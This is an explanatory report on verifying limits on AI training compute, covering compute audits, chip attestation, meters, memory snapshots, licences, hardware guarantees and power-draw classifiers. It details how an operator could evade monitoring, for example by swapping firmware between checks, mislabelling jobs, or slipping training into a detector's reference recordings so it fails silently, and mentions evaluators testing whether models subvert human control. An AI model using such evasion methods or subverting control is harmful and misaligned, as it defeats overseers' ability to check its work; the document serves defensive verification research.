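An auditor can use billing records to check the claim that chips were serving customers. At two operations per weight, a model with 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At the speed in the running example, 19% of the fleet could produce about 46 trillion tokens in two weeks. If the company billed customers for only 23 trillion, half of the claimed serving is unexplained. Chips often run less efficiently when serving customers than when training, so the auditor would first have to measure the actual rate on a sample of traffic. Free users aren't billed, so for them the auditor has only the company's usage logs.

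A developer can also hide research behind a genuine bill. Lifland and colleagues point out that an outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data and send the data back to the developer. They propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer traffic, and that auditors get enough internal access to check both promises.

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company has its own records of the developer's computing use. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes how cloud companies could use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference. An auditor could compare the results with the developer's log. The comparison is less useful when the developer owns its data centres, or when the same government controls the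 developer and the cloud company.

### The estimate of 6% error

Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging, classification and auditing would be enough to verify a slowdown, since a company under a binding cap would have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even with that incentive.

This figure comes from their reasoning about a proposed system, not from errors measured in a real audit. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they write in the blog version that they are "not very confident in any given detail". The 6% is best treated as a rough target for a system that someone still has to build and try to cheat.

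Even if the 6% error figure is right, whether it is small enough depends on the limit being checked. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported a 20% capabilities share might really be at 26%. That is still far below the 66% it started from, so the cap would have achieved most of the intended reduction. The same error would be much too large for a cap on training runs. At the example site, 6% of a year's computing is 2.2 million chip-days, enough for seven runs of 10^25 FLOP. Even if the error is only 6% of the 20% share, it comes to 438,000 chip-days, and one such run needs 289,000.

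### Whether totals are enough

Lifland claims, with "medium" confidence, that nearly every restriction depends on such accounts. One example is a deployment lag, which allows a company to use only models that are at least some months old for its own AI research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job uses a newer model, separate internal jobs from customers' jobs, and check that no chips are missing from the accounts. Required safeguards also depend on the accounts, because a company could switch off the safeguards on hidden chips.

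Evan Hubinger has argued that blocking the internal use of new models is a better way to slow AI development than moving compute to other uses. In their reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (forum names, 2026) judge a compute cap about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Either rule would need the compute accounts.

A more serious objection is that an auditor can't learn enough about individual workloads from totals. Suppose an agreement bans training without a particular kind of safety monitoring. An auditor may know that a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or that capabilities work took 19% of a company's computing, and still not know whether the monitoring was on. A covert project could also be smaller than the rounding error in the totals. On this view, the verifier needs evidence of each workload, recorded so that the operator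 can't replace it later, and separate checks for hidden workloads.

The objection applies mainly to the published percentages. Dean and Larsen's database, which lies behind them, has an entry for every job, and an auditor who can open any entry can ask about monitoring as easily as about chip-hours. Whether an auditor gets that access depends on who the auditor is. An accounting firm bound by confidentiality might be allowed to read the entries of a company in its own country. American auditors are unlikely to get the same access to a Chinese developer's log, or Chinese auditors to an American developer's. They would see only totals that they could not trace to individual jobs. Between rival states, the objection is therefore probably right, and accounts alone would not be enough. Samples of individual workloads would not be enough either, because the verifier also needs to know that the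 operator has left nothing out.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

By late 2026, outsiders were working inside two leading developers, although not as auditors of computing.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had "employee-like access" to its systems. The six-person team has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

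Anthropic mentions "compute or training information" only as an example of commercially sensitive material that it can't make public, and it offers evaluators deep access instead. METR's staff may therefore see some compute records, but their job is to assess the risks from Anthropic's models, which they can do without matching chip-hours to invoices. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

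OpenAI's access is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Each assessor has a defined task:

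- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
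- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what assessors may receive: model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. The list does not include compute logs. It may be incomplete, but none of the assessors' four tasks involves finding out how much computing OpenAI uses or what it uses it for.

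These assessors can get close access to the model, which a rival state could never expect, but they have no stated role in checking the compute records that a limit on training would depend on. Researchers who want more access have mostly asked for things other than these records. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, for example, recommends that assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

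The publication rules would also need to change for a compute audit. According to Apollo's account, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under these rules, if an engineer told a compute auditor about an unlogged cluster, the auditor couldn't report it unless the developer confirmed it or the auditor found it some other way.

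### What the records give away, and who writes them

A compute log contains no weights, but a competitor could learn from it which researchers work on what, which datasets the company values, when it started its next large model and how much compute each customer uses. Even the published percentages could be revealing, since a jump in the research share from one fortnight to the next might mean that a major training run had begun.

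The main weakness is that every figure is based on an entry written by the operator's own software. If the company relabels mchen's job as safety research, the chip-hours will still match the inventory and the power draw will still match the bill, because the chips did the work. Reconciliation can show that computing is missing from the accounts, but it does very little to expose false labels. Billing records help check jobs labelled as customer traffic, but no comparable outside record exists for jobs labelled as safety research.

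A commitment (a cryptographic fingerprint of the log) would stop the company from changing an entry later, but not from recording a false one. To find a false entry, the auditor would have to rerun some of the logged work or hear about the deception from an employee.

Legal penalties can discourage false entries. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect companies would then do a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something untrue. They accept that executives might lie anyway, or that staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Liability also would not deter a company whose government wanted the false entries, so an agreement between rival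 states would need at least part of the log to come from a source the operator can't edit.

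## Attestations and reports from the chips

The AI chip is the obvious source for a record that the operator can't edit. It carries out every operation, and its maker can build in functions that the owner can't easily change. Most proposals of this kind depend on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its firmware or the software it runs. (Firmware is the low-level code that starts and manages a chip.)

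### How attestation works

Attestation uses digital signatures, which need a pair of keys. The chip signs a message with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't forge one. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. At the factory, the maker burns a private key into the chip, where the owner can't read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
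2. When the chip starts, a function called secure boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware. Firmware without a valid signature won't run. Some chips also block old versions that the maker signed in the past.
3. As software loads, the chip computes a hash of each piece and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
4. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together and sends back the result.
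6. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report, which would contain the wrong number. If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded the approved software. The verifier learns nothing about the model, because the report contains only the chip's identity and some hashes.

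But the operator could load the approved firmware for the check and replace it afterwards. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cover the time between checks. A counter in the hardware could record every change of firmware, or the verifier could send challenges at random times and set a deadline too short for the operator to reload the approved firmware. Electricity meters could also show whether the chip had been running continuously.

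### What existing chips can attest

Nvidia's H100 already has the main parts needed for attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip, secure boot, and attestation reports that a protected area of the server's main processor checks. These features belong to a family called confidential computing. Baker and colleagues say that Huawei, Graphcore and Google have also built or announced versions of it.

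An H100 can therefore attest that it is a genuine H100 running Nvidia's firmware. This doesn't help much to verify a cap on training, because the standard firmware doesn't keep a tamper-resistant record of what the chip computed. The H100 does have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed them for debugging.

Scale is another limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an early version of Nvidia's confidential computing that worked only within a single server, while a large training run uses thousands of servers. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would do more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated the limitation in April 2026 but relied on a 2025 account, so newer products may have removed it.

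Anything beyond this requires changes to the chips or to the equipment around them. Petrie and Aarne compare four kinds:

| Change | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processors | Soonest, and outsiders can write it | The operator can run other software instead |
| New firmware | Soon, if the chip maker helps and signs it | It relies on whatever security the chip already has |
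| A device added to existing chips | Later, but without waiting for new chips | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily |
| New silicon | Years | It does nothing for chips already sold |

For new silicon, they estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. Buyers can't speed this up by asking for security features when they order. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems against state attackers, requires them to specify attestation and tamper protection while the chip is being designed.

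### Meters that count operations

A meter is the simplest report a chip could make. It counts the operations the chip has performed, and the chip signs the total.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the counters that chips already have, but the survey describes it as the weakest against an operator who wants to cheat. A design by James Petrie would scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with its own meter. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks have no protective boundary around them. The third design puts the meter in a separate processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but security then depends on one component.

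The survey suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and enclosed processors for agreements between states. It rates metering as still needing research and development, and cites a finding by Barnett and colleagues that no working prototype exists.

Reliable meters would expose a training run hidden in time that a developer had reported as idle, because the extra operations would show up in the totals.

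A meter shows how many operations a chip performed, but not what they were for. Suppose that 10,000 chips each report about 10^21 operations for the past 30 days, for a total of roughly 10^25 FLOP. That total could come from training one model up to the cap, training a hundred models at 1% of the cap each, answering customers' questions, or simulating the weather. A chip's total also doesn't show which other chips worked on the same model. If the whole site's meters add up to less than the cap, the verifier can rule out a forbidden run there in that period, but a large, busy site's total exceeds the cap within days.

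### Snapshots of chip memory

A snapshot contains much more information about what a chip was doing. In Shavit's design, the firmware briefly freezes the chip at a random moment, copies the model weights in its memory to the operator's own storage, and hashes the copy. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt. The hash commits the operator to those weights.

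The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a decoy model just before each snapshot.

Freezing chips to take snapshots slows training. A large model is split across many chips that have to stay in step, so when one stops, the others may have to wait. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, as in Shavit's calculation, a run on 10,000 chips pauses about every 86 seconds. Copying an H100's full 80 gigabytes of memory at 64 gigabytes per second would take 1.25 seconds, so the run would lose about 1.5% of its time. On 100,000 chips, the pauses would come ten times as often and the run would lose about 14%. An operator would probably accept the first loss but object to the second, so larger clusters would need less frequent snapshots of each chip.

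Each chip holds only a fragment of the model, but a fragment contains millions or billions of values, and Shavit argues that a different training run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The operator therefore has to produce a training transcript (the stored record of the run) that explains each snapshot. If fragments from two chips fit the same transcript, the chips worked on the same run, which a meter can't show. Someone still has to check by recomputation that the transcript would have produced those weights.

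The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests recording where the operator says the weights are, along with the compiled program, so that someone can check the claim later. A stricter version would let a chip run only programs that a trusted server had checked and signed.

Climate models and other scientific programs run on the same chips and have no weights to record. Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish these jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt until classifiers can tell the two apart. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator enrols. Exempting even 1% of the chips in the running example would leave enough to complete a forbidden training run within a year.

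Imposing rules through firmware has a commercial precedent. Nvidia used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips, even though its customers owned the chips.

### Attesting which program ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates the programs inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. In principle, even the machine's owner can't observe or interfere with them. Attestation lets the verifier check which program is running inside.

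Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using such environments to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the hardware sign both a temporary key and a record of the software that the machine loads first. The temporary key then signs every piece of code and data the developer loads for training. An auditor with the full logs can check the signatures and establish that this code ran on this data.

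If a rival state can't see the full logs, the protected environment could run a jointly reviewed checking program and release only the program's signed answer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar on a small scale. According to Baker and colleagues, the institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations.

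Such a report can show the purpose of a run as well as its size, because it identifies the code and data. But a matching hash proves only that the program is the one the verifier reviewed. The verifier still has to understand the program, and a developer could write training code that looks like something else. Baker and colleagues consider identifying weights and data that an operator has deliberately disguised an open problem.

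An operator can also train the forbidden model outside the protected environment and produce no report. Baker and colleagues propose firmware that the operator can't switch off and that issues a certificate for every job, so that nobody can skip or delete one. A meter that counts each chip's operations would provide a cross-check. If the meter shows 10^21 operations and the chip's certificates account for only half of them, the operator has to explain the rest.

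### Licences that run out

The owner of an undeclared chip can simply not send any of these reports. If the chip needs a licence that expires, though, it stops working properly unless someone renews the licence.

In Petrie's design, the chip generates a random number, and a licensing body signs a licence that contains this number and an amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory, then adds the amount to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the security blocks shut the chip down. A milder scheme, offline licensing, cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features after purchase.

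At the speed in the running example, a licence for 10^21 FLOP lasts one chip 29 days, and a training run that reaches the cap of 10^25 FLOP uses 10,000 licences. The licensing body can therefore limit how much computing each operator does, but it can't tell from the licences what the computing was for. An operator could use 10,000 licences issued for customer traffic on a forbidden run instead. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's recent work complied. The owner of a smuggled chip couldn't present this evidence without revealing the chip, so the chip would soon be useless.

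Whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's data centres, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will find this unacceptable. One answer is to require approval from a majority of governments before anyone can withhold a licence. Baker and colleagues describe a less drastic scheme in which a few of the operator's own chips grant the licences, and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would see every licence but could not refuse one, so it would lose the power to stop a violation.

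Treaty drafters seem undecided about offline licensing and off-switches. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Three include offline licensing and four include off-switches, while seven include on-site inspectors.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious design, FlexHEG, which combines most of these functions. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions that pass between them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

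The guarantee processors can overcome the main limitation of a meter on a single chip because they can communicate securely with one another. Each one encrypts outgoing data so that only the chips on a declared list can read it. If an outside body has to approve the list, the verifier learns before the job begins which chips will work together.

Each processor also keeps a separate count of the operations done by each chip that could have influenced the data it holds. This prevents double counting. Suppose two chips have each done 10^18 operations on a model and then exchange results. Both now hold data that depends on 2 × 10^18 operations. If they kept only a single total each and added the totals at every exchange, a second exchange would give 4 × 10^18, even with hardly any new work. For 100,000 chips, the list of counts takes up less than a megabyte. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a complete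 record of what the chips did would grow by about a gigabyte every second.

At the end, the system could issue a signed statement that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. It could also certify that no model above the threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. The same processors could block jobs that would break a rule. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules. The chips could stop working unless they installed an approved update every few months.

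The guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's reports of its work, because it can recompute small random pieces. Petrie and Aarne calculate that it would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to check one of the chip's 192 computing units. They estimate that encryption would take more, about 3% of each chip's computing power for the fast links between H100s and about 11% for all memory traffic.

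Nobody has built the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that need research and development. A simpler version might arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart judge that engineers could design and test one variant in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Replacing the network card is a promising way to do this, because large data centre companies already swap in their own. But a network card mainly handles data that leaves the server, so it couldn't monitor much of what happens inside.

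### Trust in the chip maker

Every attestation ends with a check against the chip maker's certificate. Chinese inspectors who wanted to verify an American data centre would have to trust Nvidia not to certify a false chip, and not to sign firmware that stops recording when the operator wants. They would also have to trust the US government not to order Nvidia to do either. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Shavit acknowledges that a maker and an operator might collude, and between rival states this seems to be the most serious objection to relying on the chips.

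Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to sign firmware from the chip's maker to a party that the verifier trusts. The maker would also disclose the design of the chip's security parts. Inspectors could then take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and use a microscope to compare them with the design. This is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but inspectors could examine only the parts that matter for security. They would also have to check the design for hidden functions, since a chip that matches its design could still contain them.

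With FlexHEG, the parties could avoid relying on any one manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting each chip with three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. A single dishonest manufacturer then could not falsify a report, as long as the other two were independent of it.

A survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture concludes that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey.

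### Older chips and physical tampering

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full governance through the chips is not yet available for most hardware. Firmware updates could add some functions to recent chips. For a chip that can't attest to its own firmware, Shavit suggests pairing it permanently with a server processor that can. Replacing the chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the price of four million new H100s at $120 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten think sensors outside the chips might cover older chips, but leave open whether the sensors would work in every case.

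People with physical access to commercial processors have broken their attestation, and an operator always has physical access to its own chips. The private key that signs the reports needs the most protection, because anyone who extracts it can sign false reports that pass every check.

A verifier may only need to detect tampering, not prevent it. Petrie and Aarne expect enclosures that show signs of having been opened to be simpler and quicker to build than ones that destroy the chip, because the first kind probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors could look for opened enclosures on the chips they already sample, but this works only if the tampering leaves marks they can recognise.

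Licences and other rules about future use need stronger protection, because an operator who openly breaks the agreement doesn't mind leaving signs of tampering. The best commercial enclosures protect small processors that store cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard, all from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat.

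The other reply is to move verification out of the AI chip. Baker and colleagues favour separate monitoring devices, which engineers can design for security without slowing down the chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that computes hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Each side can watch the parts the other supplied, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. Monitoring from outside the chip is less direct, because the chip's operations have to be inferred from data or electrical signals.

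### What American law asked for in 2026

The American bill closest to these proposals, the Chip Security Act, deals with smuggling. A House committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit.

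According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspections, signals that reveal a chip's location, and "company attestations", which are a company's own statements without the cryptographic checks described above. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this.

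On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The House's defence bill included the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

Under the March text, a mechanism could satisfy the law by showing whether someone had diverted a chip, without counting operations, recording weights or identifying programs. The requirement also applies only to chips abroad, so it would give a foreign verifier no new information about data centres in the United States.

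## Telling training from inference by power draw and chip counters

Every operation uses electricity, so a power cable carries some information about what a chip is computing. A verifier that clamps its own meter onto the cable doesn't have to trust the chip maker. A cheaper option is to read the counters that every recent Nvidia chip already keeps, such as those for temperature and power draw, but the operator's software could forge those readings. In 2026 researchers published four tests of whether such signals can separate training from inference. Undisguised training was easy to recognise, but disguised training was sometimes much harder. None of the tests measured a whole data centre.

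### Why training has a rhythm

A developer trains a large model on thousands of chips. Each chip works through its own part of a batch, and then the chips exchange results so that they all make the same update to the weights. No chip can start the next batch until the exchange is over. The chips therefore all draw a lot of power while they compute, and less while they wait for one another. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this pattern from published measurements. In that model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and computing takes up 55% to 80% of it.

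Estimates of the dip in power vary widely. Ko and Zhu assume about 30%. *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for smoothing a data centre's power draw, reports that large clusters of modern chips may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. At the site in the running example, where the chips draw up to 70 megawatts, even a 30% dip would be 21 megawatts. Swings like this reach the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a computing workload caused a swing every 2.5 seconds, which Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found in a year of measurements and at first mistook for an instability in the grid.

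Chips that serve customers have no common schedule. Requests arrive at random, and the software adds new ones to the batch and drops finished ones at every step. Reading a prompt takes a burst of computation, while generating the answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Power therefore rises and falls irregularly. The difference from training grows with the number of chips. If the power draw of 100 chips rises and falls in step, the combined swing is 100 times that of one chip, but if the chips are answering unrelated requests, their swings partly cancel and the total is only about ten times that of one chip.

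The slow rhythm in power draw almost disappears on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, report that on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the rhythm changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. But each training step also ends with an update to the weights, which inference never makes. The update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the chip's current dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip is the clearest sign of training.

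### Classifiers trained on examples

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use such signals to check for forbidden work. The usual way is to record many examples of permitted and forbidden work on the verifier's own chips, then train a classifier to sort new recordings into those two categories. The other is to record the permitted work on the operator's chips and later flag anything that differs from it.

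Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier that tells training from inference by the current a chip draws. They clamped a current probe, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cable of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and made 930 five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 freely available language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads such as sorting. The classifier used the pattern of the current and ignored its absolute size. On models it hadn't trained on, it sorted 97% of recordings correctly into training, inference and everything else, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

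Such a fast probe is probably unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to 38,000 readings a second. A bigger limitation is that their inference tests only involved reading prompts. In practice, inference chips also spend much of their time generating answers, which loads them differently.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used the chip's own counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They read nine counters once a second: power draw, temperature, two measures of how busy the chip was, memory in use, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the server. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included non-AI work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, and wrongly flagged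 3.06% of the other work as training.

The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, scoring at least 99.4% on undisguised work from a GPU type left out of its training data. It needed data on changes over time, though. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simpler test based on how much arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory, and 101 of 286 inference set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

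Reading the counters doesn't slow the chip down, but the verifier has to trust the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't alter the readings, replace them on their way to the verifier, or tamper with the classifier. If the operator owns the chips, ensuring this requires the kind of secure hardware described in the previous section. Rahman has since started building external sensors because an evader could forge the counter readings (*adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*). An early experiment supports the idea. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a cheap power meter and found that some disguised training made the rest of the computer draw about 100 watts more than usual, which the chip's counters didn't show.

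### Comparing with recordings of permitted work

A classifier can fail on kinds of work its designers didn't include. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings from an H200. One flagged every recording of permitted prompt reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference.

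Kimpson's detector takes the second approach. It learned only from recordings of permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle). The study's recordings total 23.4 hours, and those from the test day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds. That count includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

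An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. When the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. The detector would suit an inference-only rule, but under an ordinary cap, the operator would first have to declare every kind of work it does, and inspectors would have to record each one.

Those recordings are the weak point. Kimpson used two sets. The detector learned from the first set what permitted work looks like, then scored each new five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of the windows in the second set stayed below.

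If the inspectors forget to record idle chips in both sets, the detector treats idling as a violation. In one such test it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which made it useless, but the failure would be hard to overlook. If idle chips are missing only from the first set, the idle windows in the second set get high scores and raise the threshold, in one test from 0.629 to 0.786. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. This would have looked the same to the verifier as a working detector and an honest operator.

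A dishonest operator could cause the same silent failure by training during the recording. The threshold is set at the 95th percentile, so it falls within the range of the training scores once training makes up about 5% of the second set. In Kimpson's data, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work was enough to hide the hardest case completely.

Inspectors therefore have to watch the recording closely enough to know that the chip isn't training. They also need several sessions, because a detector using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. They can then test the detector on known training. This check would have exposed the detector that silently failed for lack of idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. But the known training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because the detector with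 the 18 added windows still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed the hidden run. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

### One false alarm on 100,000 chips

If the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours applied to each of the 100,000 chips at the example site, there would be about 11,000 false alarms an hour (100,000 / 8.8). Shavit assumed that an inspector could examine about four chips a day.

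The true false-alarm rate could be much lower or much higher. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came during that time. It generated answers for only 28 minutes. No alarms occurred in those minutes, but the true rate while generating answers could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, the upper end of Kimpson's 95% range. On a site where every chip was serving customers, that would be 630,000 false alarms an hour.

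The verifier could count how many chips are in alarm at once instead of investigating each alarm. Suppose a false alarm lasts ten seconds. At 11,000 false alarms an hour, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in false alarm at any time. A forbidden run that reaches the cap of 10^25 FLOP within a year needs 289,000 chip-days, so it occupies at least 790 chips on average. A threshold of 300 simultaneous alarms would easily separate the two. At 630,000 false alarms an hour, however, about 1,750 chips would be in false alarm at any time, and the verifier would need to know the usual level very well to notice 790 more. Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06% would cause a similar problem, with about 3,000 chips in false alarm at once.

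This calculation also assumes that false alarms on different chips are independent, but a software update or a new model for customers could trigger thousands of them at once.

### One meter for a whole site

One meter on the main power supply replaces 100,000 separate detectors, and the rhythm of a large training run should be clearest there. Kimpson and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, using Ko and Zhu's model of power draw during training and their own model for inference. In each simulation, one large workload used 90% of the site's AI power while several small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. The detector had to classify the large workload as training or inference from five minutes of readings.

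The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. A hot chip or a congested cable slows every step, so a test that looks for a peak at one exact frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies in each of 23 narrow frequency bands, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. Then it looks for the strongest path from the first frame to the last:

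score = largest value, over all paths, of (sum of L − number of bands jumped) / 36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen band's strength to the median band's strength in the same frame. A path can follow a rhythm that drifts between bands, but it loses one point for each step to a neighbouring band. Inference has no persistent rhythm, so its paths jump between bands following noise and score low. The threshold was about 0.91, so the bands along a path have to be about 2.5 times as strong as the median band, before any deduction for steps.

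With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of inference recordings, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with a meter that averaged over a full second, because that smooths out a power cycle that repeats once a second.

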